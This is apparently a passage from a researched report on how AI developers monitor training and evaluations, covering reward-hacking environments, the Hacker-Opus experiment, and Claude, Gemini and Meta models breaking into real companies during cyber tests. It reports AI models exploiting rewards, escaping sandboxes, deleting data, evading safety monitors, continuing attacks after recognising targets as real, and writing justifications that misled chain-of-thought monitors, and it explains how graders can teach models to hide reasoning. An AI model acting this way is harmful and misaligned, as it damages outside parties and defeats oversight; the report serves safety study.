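By spring, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than those tools could vet them, and a person had to judge each environment that the tools flagged. The company also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. In April, it froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. During the freeze, the teams responsible for monitoring and environment quality rebuilt the underlying software, and each environment's owners tested and repaired it. Anthropic introduced a common specification for environments and rewards, rebuilt its review process and required every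 repaired environment to pass review again before it could enter another run.

During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix and kept them out until they were fixed. The problems included broken tasks and misconfiguration as well as reward hacking, so the figure doesn't measure how often models cheated. It also doesn't measure the share of training affected, because a model may attempt some tasks far more often than others. But it shows that many defective environments had passed the earlier checks or had stayed in use after those checks flagged them.

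Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer than necessary. A higher detection rate would not have helped in these cases, because the monitor had already flagged the environments. Reviewers who see many false alarms have reason to doubt the next flag, and the owners of an environment presumably have reason to keep it in use. Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working with environment owners to make the flags more accurate.

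More thorough filtering may have a drawback. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that selecting against the reward hacking a developer observes may only hide a model's tendency to cheat, by pushing it towards tricks that are more likely to go undetected. Baker and colleagues raised the same worry about repairing loopholes at OpenAI. The risk depends partly on when a developer finds the flaw. If the developer removes a broken task before training begins, the model never gets to cheat at it and so cannot learn from it which tricks go undetected. Removing tasks one by one after a model has exploited them is closer to the selection that Redwood describes.

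### What happened when Anthropic left the flaws in

Anthropic also tested how the flawed environments might affect a model. It deliberately trained a large, Opus-sized model on 80 real RL environments that allowed reward hacking. Monitoring had caught models exploiting some of these environments during actual training runs, and environment-quality reviewers had identified the others as hackable. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi et al., 2026) calls the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

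The researchers then put the model into simulated situations. Some were modelled on the Hugging Face breach and on an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Another language model produced the results of every tool call, so no real system was at risk. Hacker-Opus tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated infrastructure belonging to the company and to other organisations. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

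Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several of its publicly available models. None misbehaved to the same degree as Hacker-Opus. The comparison with the earlier version is more informative because it shows that Hacker-Opus was not this reckless before the training. However, it does not fully separate the effect of the environments' flaws from the effect of additional RL. Comparing Hacker-Opus with a model trained for equally long on repaired versions of the 80 environments would do that, but Anthropic's summary of the experiment mentions no such model.

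Qi and colleagues found no evidence that the misbehaviour extended to self-preservation, sabotage of research, or attempts to gain reward beyond the task at hand. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Hacker-Opus was no worse than the ordinary Opus model on tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, or to escape to the internet when somebody tried to persuade it. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

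This makes the model less alarming in ordinary conversation, but it does little to reassure a developer, because RL and many evaluations consist of graded tasks. A developer that tested Hacker-Opus only in ordinary conversations could conclude that it was safe and then give it a cybersecurity evaluation, the kind of task most likely to make it misbehave.

Other work also supports a link between cheating in training and wider misbehaviour. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models which learned to reward hack in the company's production environments went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom followed this up at AISI in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and published their code and some of the models. Their work did not depend on Anthropic's private training environments, so other researchers can examine it.

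Anthropic concludes that its investment in finding and repairing such environments is a major reason why its released models are unlikely to show more dangerous forms of reward seeking. The experiment supports a weaker version of this conclusion, that environments of the kind Anthropic's reviews catch can do serious damage when a model trains on 80 of them together. It does not establish how much harm they do in a normal training mix, where they are mixed with many sound ones. It also cannot measure the effect of flaws that the reviews miss, because Anthropic chose the environments from those it had already found. Besides filtering, developers can add environments designed to teach aligned behaviour, which the researchers found could substantially reduce reward hacking.

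### The search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's released models had meanwhile done some of these things to real systems. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on July 21, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. TechSpot reported that the search covered 141,006 runs and that the three incidents occurred in six of them.

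Anthropic's later assessment added a fourth incident. All four took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. The same outside partner had built all the exercises. Claude's prompts stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence that the systems were real |
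|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it | Kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against this |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
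| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated third-party accounts | Concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet examined in the same depth |

The July search missed the Opus 4.6 case, which dated from January, because, as at OpenAI, the search did not cover all the relevant transcripts. Anthropic had looked only at transcripts from evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To work quickly, it had used an AI agent to find them, and the agent missed a set that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while assembling transcripts for METR's investigation.

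A follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered its questions about which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Without those details, outsiders could not tell what the search had left out, despite its size.

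Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, along with transcripts from many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, from RL environments, and from subagents (agents to which another agent hands part of its work). A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

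Finding all four cases again is a useful check, but four are too few to establish a high detection rate. If detections were independent, a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The cases were also alike, since they came from one partner's evaluations, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search, so other kinds of incident might be harder to find.

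The first stage of the search passed on only transcripts with signs of internet access, so it would have missed a model that cheated on a coding task or misled its grader without leaving such signs. The result is reasonable evidence that serious intrusions into outside systems were rare in Anthropic's stored transcripts. It does not show how common other misbehaviour was in training, even though the search included transcripts from RL environments. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* drew attention to how long it took to find the January case. Anthropic had the record of that break-in all along, but it lacked a routine for reading the transcript and recognising the problem.

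### When the reasoning misled the monitor

In July, Anthropic explained the incidents mainly as operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of the simulation. It withdrew this explanation after a closer study, in which researchers restarted the models from particular points in the transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was not a simulation, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but largely continued to attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

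The same problem affects monitors. When Anthropic tested several on the incidents, it found that an offline monitor that read the chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Anthropic's new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The cyber classifiers that accompany the publicly released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two.

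Reading the CoT helped OpenAI's 2025 monitor because the model openly described its cheating. Mythos 5 instead wrote a justification, which the monitor accepted. In another Anthropic test, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool results without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. To guard against misleading justifications, a developer could have one reviewer read the evidence without the model's commentary and compare its verdict with that of a second reviewer who has read both. Network logs offer a similar check, and OpenAI's security investigator already uses them.

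Anthropic also searched its training for the source of this biased reasoning but found no definitive root cause. Examples appeared in RL transcripts, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding such reasoning. This weakens the simplest version of the company's earlier hypothesis that flawed environments had helped to cause the incidents, but it does not rule the hypothesis out. For instance, reward hacking could have made the models more reckless without making their reasoning more biased.

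In a simulated version of the exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In a related reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so it is uncertain how they would behave on a real network.

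### Blocking actions in evaluations and training

By August 31, Anthropic had added real-time detection to its internal evaluations. A classifier checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If it detects any of these, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike OpenAI's training monitors, it can prevent a breach, but only if it recognises the attempt from the transcript so far.

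Anthropic had paused its internal cyber evaluations briefly while it put this in place, and external ones for longer. It also ran automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations. In evaluations that used its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking out of the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had used various misconfigurations, but compromised no systems outside the sandbox by doing so. The company moved high-risk cyber evaluations to stronger isolation and had unreleased models test that isolation for weaknesses.

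The four incidents occurred in an outside partner's environment, so stronger internal controls would not have prevented them. Anthropic therefore asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt the same basic precautions. Before each evaluation, partners should confirm that the sandbox has no unintended connection, check that the task has a solution, and state in the prompt which systems the model may access. They should also monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously, and end any run that goes outside its permitted scope.

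Anthropic extended its offline monitoring to most other internal work by frontier agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Better monitors cannot fix this problem, because an agent started outside the usual system may also be unmonitored.

Anthropic says it modified the classifier for training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. If the classifier simply ended an attempt whenever it detected an escape, the model would lose the chance to score, and RL could teach the model to evade detection, as in OpenAI's experiment with penalties. Anthropic's post does not explain the modification, so outsiders cannot judge whether it removes that incentive completely.

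Anthropic had paused higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks while it built this version. By August 31, most RL had resumed, with the classifier running in the higher-risk environments. Some of those environments remained paused, pending either manual review by staff or an updated classifier.

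## Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the makers of open-weight models

Google DeepMind has published a detailed plan for monitoring AI agents at work inside Google, but the plan does not cover models in training. Meta's and xAI's practices are harder to establish in either setting. DeepSeek, Mistral and other companies that release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have explained their training methods at length, but these descriptions do not show whether anyone reads the transcripts from training.

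In the table, "no statement found" refers to documents that Google DeepMind published between April and July 2026. "Unclear" means that the evidence does not settle the question either way.

| Developer | Says it monitors training runs | Says it monitors internal use | Figures on monitoring | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | No statement found | Yes | About a million tasks reviewed, but no detection rate | METR studied monitoring there in early 2026 |
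| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | METR studied monitoring there in early 2026 |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | METR has had access for evaluations, which is a different kind of check |
| Open-weight developers | Mostly unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Anyone can test the released models, but not the training runs |

### Google DeepMind's plan for its own agents

*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) introduced DeepMind's AI Control Roadmap on June 18. The plan treats an agent much as a security team would treat an employee who might turn disloyal. Because the agent has access to the company's systems, DeepMind limits and monitors what it does, even if training seems to have made it trustworthy. To list what a misaligned agent might try, DeepMind adapted MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of human attackers' tactics.

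Trusted AI systems supervise the agent by reviewing its reasoning, plans and actions. DeepMind accepts delayed review of low-risk actions that staff can reverse. For the most dangerous actions, such as a major cyber attack, it wants a supervisor to step in before the action takes effect. The plan sets four levels of detection, based on how well a model could evade monitoring, and three levels of prevention and response, based on how much harm it could do. DeepMind currently reads the chain of thought, but expects this to stop being enough as models learn to hide their reasoning. It would then rely more on the model's behaviour and perhaps its internal activity.

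An agent's permissions would also depend on its task. Four Flynn, DeepMind's vice-president of security, told Fortune (2026) that an agent might have access to something in one workflow and lose it minutes later in another. The monitoring system therefore needs a baseline of normal behaviour for each workflow. Flynn also said that part of the plan was already in production, but Diario TI noted that the company had not said which part.

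DeepMind has tested a prototype monitor on about a million coding-agent tasks. It reviews the record of each task without delaying the agent, and passes suspicious cases to people. Most of the flagged events came from agents that misinterpreted an instruction or went too far in pursuing the user's goal. In March, OpenAI had drawn much the same conclusion about its own coding agents. DeepMind used the results to build a live monitor for another agent, Gemini Spark, so that it can respond to problems such as accidental data deletion as they happen.

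Readers can't calculate coverage from the million tasks the prototype reviewed unless they also know how many tasks the agents performed over the same period. If the agents performed 20 million, coverage was 5%. Shah and Flynn say that DeepMind constantly measures coverage, recall and response time, but they don't publish the figures.

"Most" is also hard to interpret without a count. If the prototype flagged one task in 1,000, it produced 1,000 flags, and up to 499 of them could have had causes other than misunderstanding or eagerness, including false alarms or the cases that matter most.

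### Why the plan does not cover training runs

Shah and Flynn describe the roadmap as a framework for the AI that DeepMind deploys "within Google". An agent at work normally uses a fixed version of a model. If it deletes the wrong files, staff can restore them and restrict its access. During training, a successful trick can also change the model itself, and undoing that may take a rollback like Anthropic's. The same model could review both work tasks and training runs, but a million reviewed work tasks are not evidence that DeepMind has reviewed any training transcripts.

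A good argument for monitoring deployed agents first is that they handle real code and data, while most training takes place in closed-off environments. But in September an OpenAI model in training escaped and reached the live internet, which weakens this argument. A model can also carry a habit from training into its work, where monitoring may catch it only after training has made it common.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, makes the same distinction. It defines capability levels at which DeepMind must assess and reduce particular risks. Once a model reaches one of the levels for AI research or misalignment, DeepMind requires safeguards that reduce the risk to an acceptable level before external release or high-risk internal use. These safeguards may include monitoring, but DeepMind explicitly does not require them for "further development".

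DeepMind's commitment to monitor is conditional even for internal use. A model reaches the level for stealth and situational awareness when DeepMind cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without additional safeguards. DeepMind then periodically assesses the risk, including from high-risk internal use. If it judges that risk unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring.

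In the framework, DeepMind also says it can "proactively monitor a model's capabilities throughout the entire lifecycle". This refers to testing what successive versions of the model can do, including after a post-training run (training that follows pretraining, such as RL), rather than monitoring the training itself. Such a test might show that a model has become better at hacking, but not that it had spent the previous week cheating on its coding tasks. DeepMind says more generally that it applies safety and security measures during training, without saying that it reads transcripts.

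*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) confirms that DeepMind has built monitors into agents deployed inside the company and is working to improve their quality, coverage and efficiency, but gives no figures. Neither the summary nor the framework's provisions on risk assessment and safeguards mention monitoring training runs. Google DeepMind's website still listed version 3.1 as the latest on July 29, and a search on December 4, 2026 found no model card for the newer Gemini 4 Argon.

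DeepMind may nevertheless monitor its training without having announced it. Anthropic did so for at least two months before its disclosure in April 2026.

DeepMind is much more open about its research on monitoring. Shah and Farquhar argue that the chain of thought is useful for monitoring hard tasks, because a model that needs long reasoning has to write down the steps it depends on, and a monitor should find relevant information there. On an easy task, the model may not need its written reasoning, which can then be a poor guide to how it reached the answer. DeepMind reports experiments that support this argument.

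Shah and Farquhar accept that the argument shows only that the information is present, not that a reader will understand it. Even readable reasoning can mislead a monitor, as Claude Mythos 5's reasoning did.

The team has also studied ways to remove the incentive to cheat, so that less depends on detecting it. Its method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), rewards each step according to whether an overseer expects it to lead to a good outcome, rather than by what the whole sequence achieves. A model then gains nothing from a trick that works only several steps later, even if the overseer would have missed it. Publishing MONA does not show whether DeepMind trains Gemini this way.

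METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents used inside Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. But Diario TI compared what the companies had disclosed up to October 30 and found no published outside review of DeepMind's monitoring system comparable to METR's tests at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The Gemini intrusions

In May 2026, Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Irregular, the outside firm running the test, had given the model internet access by mistake. Gemini was supposed to retrieve information from a fictional company, but a real company had the same name, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Gemini guessed a password to get into that company's service. In the other two cases, it searched the web for the company's name, found other companies' credentials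 in public repositories and used them.

Google said that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it realised that it had reached real companies. It reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Gemini behaved better than Claude Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that a company was real. But Gemini stopped only after gaining access, which limited the damage without preventing the intrusions.

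Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that Gemini had thought the websites were part of the test. Anthropic withdrew a similar explanation for Claude's attacks because of its own experiments. Google may be right about Gemini, but its public explanation is not based on a published experiment of that kind.

The public learned of the intrusions in September, when The Wall Street Journal reported them and Google confirmed the report. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported that Irregular had told the affected AI developers about the problem in late July. It is unclear whether Google had noticed before then. If not, the intrusions went undetected at Google for about two months. If Google had noticed, it knew about a flaw in the tests run by a firm its competitors also used, and the public record does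 not show that it warned those competitors.

Google told the three companies about the intrusions but said that it did not need to announce them publicly because its safety checks had worked as intended. That is a weak reason for staying silent, because by Google's own account the intrusions ended when the model stopped on its own, and outsiders cannot tell whether a monitor would have raised an alarm if it had continued. According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google also did not regard the behaviour as misalignment. If a developer discloses only what it classes as misalignment, outsiders cannot check the classification.

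The intrusions provide little information about Gemini's training runs, but they do expose a gap in DeepMind's coverage of evaluations. DeepMind's June plan would probably not have closed it, because the plan covers agents deployed inside Google and another company ran this test. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar gaps.

### Meta's disclosure and xAI's model cards

Meta's incident also began in a test by Irregular. Citing unnamed sources, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed an intrusion on August 5. A spokesperson said that Irregular's misconfiguration had given the model internet access, and that the model then exploited a security vulnerability in the other company's systems (CNN, quoted in Willison 2026).

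Irregular said the incident was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Even if the model did not have to break out of the sandbox, it still attacked a system outside the exercise, and a monitor for misbehaviour should have caught the attack.

Meta's explanation of how the model got online leaves out who discovered the intrusion and how soon. On NPR, Huo (2026) called the company's statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. In a letter of August 7, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations unacceptable when the stakes are this high, and asked for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for evaluations of frontier models. Such obligations might have forced Meta to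 give a fuller account of this incident, but rules limited to evaluations would not cover monitoring during training.

xAI's public documents cover somewhat different ground. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) explains that the company's risk framework deals with two main categories, malicious use and loss of control. The second category includes behaviour that training monitors are meant to find. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, again has a section on loss of control, in which xAI measures the model's behaviour.

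The April card lists a rule-breaking rate of 0.30 for Grok 4.20 on AgentHarm, which asks a model to carry out harmful tasks in several steps. On AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in material the model reads, the attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.33. These results give some indication of how the released model responds to users and attackers, but they do not show how often it cheated during training or whether xAI would have noticed.

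In the part of the card on malicious use, xAI lists "real-time safety monitoring" among further measures it might explore. This suggests that xAI did not yet have the form of monitoring it had in mind, at least for that purpose. It is weak evidence about whether xAI monitors training, because a developer could review training transcripts afterwards without a real-time system. METR's work does not settle the question either. METR's *Featured Research* lists xAI among the companies that have given it access to models for its evaluations and research, but xAI was not one of the four companies in METR's study of internal agents.

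### What open-weight developers reveal about training

Open-weight developers often publish technical reports that describe each stage of training. For monitoring, the most useful detail in these reports is whether training rewards or penalises the reasoning text itself, because this can affect what a model later reveals there. Reports from 2025 on five models show how much the practice varies:

| Model | How RL treated the reasoning text |
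|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Rewarded consistent use of one language, and a grader for harmlessness also read the text |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | Penalised length, but it is unclear whether graders read the text |
| Zhipu's GLM-4.5 | Unclear |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-7B | Rewarded correct answers only, with no separate reward for the reasoning |
| Mistral's Magistral | Rewarded use of the same language as the question, and penalised excessive length |

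DeepSeek's report describes R1's training particularly clearly. The company first fine-tuned the model on long examples of reasoning that it had edited and filtered for readability. It then used RL to reward correct answers and consistent language. Next it collected new examples and discarded those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code in the reasoning. In a final stage of RL, one grader scored helpfulness from the final output alone, while another scored harmlessness from both the reasoning and the output.

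A reward for consistent language should help monitors, because it discourages reasoning that is hard to follow. The harmlessness grader is more worrying, because it could teach a model to leave harmful content out of its reasoning, much as the model in OpenAI's penalty experiment learned to hide its cheating. But DeepSeek's grader checked for harmful content, not admissions of cheating, so OpenAI's result does not show that R1 learned to conceal anything.

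Filtering training examples can have a similar effect without any reward. Alibaba removed reasoning that showed signs of guesswork, or that contradicted the final answer, from the examples it used to start training Qwen3. This may have taught the model to guess less often, but it may also have taught the model to present guesses as proper arguments, which would make them harder for a monitor to detect.

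Kimi K2's length penalty raises a different problem, because it limited the model's reasoning to about a paragraph at most, and brief reasoning was generally harder to monitor in OpenAI's tests. Moonshot had an ordinary commercial reason to keep the reasoning short, since every extra word uses computing power, and the penalty does not imply that the company wanted to hide what the model was doing.

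For GLM-4.5, Zhipu trained separate expert models for reasoning, general conversation and work as an agent, then combined what they had learned into one model. The graders may have treated the reasoning of each expert model differently. A test on mathematical problems could therefore find that the combined model reasons openly, even if it reveals less of its reasoning when it works as an agent with tools.

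One open-weight developer, MiniMax, describes watching for reward hacking while training its M1 model. The grader tended to give longer reasoning higher scores, and the model learned to exploit this. MiniMax's staff repeatedly caught the problem and recalibrated the grader during the run. This monitoring was narrow, because they were looking for one known trick that shows up in the length of the text. A reviewer looking for deception or unauthorised access would have to read the text itself.

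These reports all describe models from 2025, and the developers have since released newer ones. The reports are better evidence of what developers were willing to publish than of how those companies train or monitor models now.

### Openness about method and openness about monitoring

A report on monitoring describes what happened during training, including how many transcripts somebody reviewed, what they found and whether they changed the run. A report on method can describe the data, training stages and scoring rules without including any of this. DeepSeek, for example, could publish its whole scoring rule without mentioning any attempt in which R1 exploited it.

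OpenAI has published far more than DeepSeek about its monitoring, so readers can better judge whether anybody would notice its models cheating. But its August post left unclear whether its reward models could read the chain of thought. DeepSeek disclosed this for both graders in R1's final stage, which gives readers more evidence about whether training might have taught the model to hide its reasoning.

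Developers also have more incentive to publish their methods than to describe their monitoring. A detailed method attracts researchers and lets other companies build on the model, which is often part of the reason for releasing it. An account of monitoring mostly draws attention to failures and carries a security risk. A developer that publishes its method but says nothing about monitoring may therefore have a good monitoring system or none at all.

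Open weights allow one kind of check that outsiders cannot make on a closed model. A researcher can download R1, give it tasks with a known loophole and measure how often its written reasoning mentions using the loophole. Researchers with enough computing power can also repeat parts of the training and read every transcript. They would not learn whether DeepSeek noticed the model exploiting loopholes in the original run or fixed the tasks that rewarded this, because the released parameters come from the end of training and the company keeps the transcripts.

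## Training that accidentally graded models' reasoning at OpenAI and Anthropic

DeepSeek deliberately let a grader read R1's reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic did much the same by accident during part of the RL training for several of their released models. Their graders should have received each transcript without the chain of thought, but a mistake left it in for some environments.

Suppose a model attempts a research task twice and submits the same report both times, but in one attempt it notes in its reasoning that it could not open a source and guessed a figure. A grader that sees only the reports has to score them equally, while one that also sees the reasoning might give the attempt with the admission six points out of ten and the other nine. Training then makes reasoning without the admission more likely, so the model learns to leave it out but not necessarily to stop guessing.

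The developer intends the reward to be R(y), which depends only on the output y. The error replaces this with R(c, y), which also depends on the chain of thought c. Training then rewards reasoning for how it reads as well as for the output it leads to.

A better monitor cannot fully repair this damage, because the problem is in the text it reads. Several monitors help little if they all read the same text. The developer may also mistake concealment for better behaviour, as with Astra's lower count of flags.

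Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview gives some idea of what a developer could lose. The company tested a key component of its RL monitoring on a set of realistic reward hacks. The component detected about 90% of the kinds of hack often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe issue had they appeared in training. That figure is not the share of individual transcripts detected. The monitoring withstood a single attempt to disguise the hacks, but not repeated attempts.

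Anthropic considered the repeated attempts unrealistically adversarial because it does not train its models against these monitors. That is less reassuring when training accidentally grades the chain of thought, because the grader can put similar pressure on the model.

### The affected models and how the errors came to light

Anthropic disclosed its first case, which concerned Claude Opus 4, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 28, 2025). Redwood Research attributes the case to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid training on the chain of thought, and credits METR and Anthropic with clearing the matter up.

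The next two cases were technical errors. In February, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed the smaller one, which affected under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. In April, Anthropic disclosed a separate error that exposed the CoT in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL attempts and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In Mythos Preview's training, this error affected only office work, tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems.

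Anthropic's August risk report, which The Next Web dates to August 14, added four more models. OpenAI disclosed its own cases in a dedicated post. *Understanding the Recent AI Grading Issues at OpenAI* (Miller, 2026) covered that post on May 9.

| Model | Share of RL attempts affected | Where the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% from the first error; 0.2% in the August estimate | System card, February 2026; risk update, April 2026; risk report, August 2026 |
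| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% in the April estimate; 5.1% in the August estimate | Risk update, April 2026; risk report, August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | Risk report, August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | Risk report, August 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% | Risk report, August 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | Dedicated post, by May 9, 2026 |

GPT-5.4 Instant was also affected. Miller says at most 3.8% of training samples were affected for OpenAI's most affected models, so some of these models may have had more exposure than GPT-5.4 Thinking.

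The August figures, as thezvi quotes them, are estimates of the share of attempts that had exposed reasoning and that Anthropic then trained on. The April figure was for attempts affected by the error, and this difference may explain why the Mythos Preview figure fell from about 8% to 5.1%. Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's post also applies the 8% to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gave that figure only for Mythos Preview, and its later estimate for Opus 4.6 is far lower.

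OpenAI found its cases by building a system that detects when training has exposed the CoT to a grader, then scanning its past runs. Anthropic's April passage, which the company partly redacted to protect intellectual property, does not explain how it found the error. By August, Anthropic admitted that it had more than once believed it had removed almost every source of exposure, then found others through further analysis. A news report carried by the trading platform Webull described the 2.7% as a lower bound.

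Redwood Research guesses that noticing Anthropic's large error should have taken a few hours of work, and that a reasonably reliable process for preventing it would have taken a couple of weeks, though it calls its reconstruction of events inside Anthropic wild speculation. It suggests checking what the grader received in 100 randomly chosen attempts. If 8% of attempts are faulty, this check will almost certainly find at least one. At OpenAI's rate of 1.5%, the chance is 78%, and at 0.01% it is only about 1%. For rare errors, a developer could instead alter the reasoning in a sample of transcripts, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the reward changes.

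Anthropic has since begun hiding the reasoning from graders by default and adding tripwires that trigger if a grader receives it anyway, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August document. The company aims to keep exposure below 0.1% of attempts. This would be a large improvement on Mythos Preview, but would still allow up to ten times the share affected by the first Opus 4.6 error. Redwood thought even that error might have influenced the model's behaviour because it came so late in training.

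### What OpenAI compared

OpenAI investigated whether the exposure had made its models harder to monitor and concluded that any effect was unlikely to be substantial. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI based this conclusion on three kinds of evidence.

OpenAI first tested whether seeing the reasoning changed the graders' scores, because access to it does no harm if a grader ignores it. OpenAI compared the scores of a grader that could see the reasoning with those of one that could not. The two agreed about as often as two graders with slightly different prompts, neither of which could see the reasoning. Any effect of the reasoning on the scores was therefore too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording the prompt.

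OpenAI then checked the models using the monitorability score from its December 2025 research, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, it also reran the training, presumably with the reasoning hidden from the grader, and the score did not change. This is the strongest comparison because it comes closest to isolating the effect of the error. OpenAI did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reasons at length and for which CoT monitoring matters more.

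OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the CoT, to see how much pressure it would take to change the reasoning. Various amounts of RL did not change the properties the researchers measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. In all but one of these experiments, OpenAI graded the CoT in more samples than it had when training any of the affected released models.

### Redwood's agreement and its doubts

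OpenAI sent Redwood Research an early draft of the post and revised it in response to Redwood's criticism. Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis and had no major objections to the monitorability score or the methods behind it. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying these models that news of the error would otherwise have caused.

The reviewer mainly doubted whether OpenAI's comparisons could detect a small but important effect. Two graders with differently worded prompts might disagree in, say, 3% of cases. A comparison that noisy cannot rule out that the reasoning changes the verdict in 1% of cases, and 1% might matter in a very large training run.

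Redwood gives an example. In 0.1% of the attempts where the grader could see the CoT, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions that it wants power. The grader marks down those attempts and ignores the reasoning in all the others. Over the course of training, the model learns to stop mentioning this aim. Nothing else about its reasoning changes, so the monitorability score stays constant and the two graders still agree almost every time. The penalised attempts would make up 0.1% of 1.5% of the total, or 15 in every million. (Redwood's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetical slip, but the example does not depend on it.)

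Frontier runs are so large that even fifteen in a million can amount to a lot of training. Redwood supposes that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. If the reasoning swayed the grader in 1% of the exposed attempts, the pressure would fall on up to 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thinks this is plausibly more RL than almost any research on the subject has used. OpenAI's own experiments partly address this concern, because most of them applied grading to more samples than the accident did. But they measured traits such as confidence, and a model might learn to suppress a rare admission about its aims much faster than it learns to sound more confident.

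Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the error had suppressed signs of power-seeking or similar aims. Even then, an attempt to do something damaging would probably be visible in the CoT. The greater loss would be evidence about the model's aims, which researchers would need in order to correct the model. The model might also misbehave in subtle ways, or pass its misalignment to successors trained on its output.

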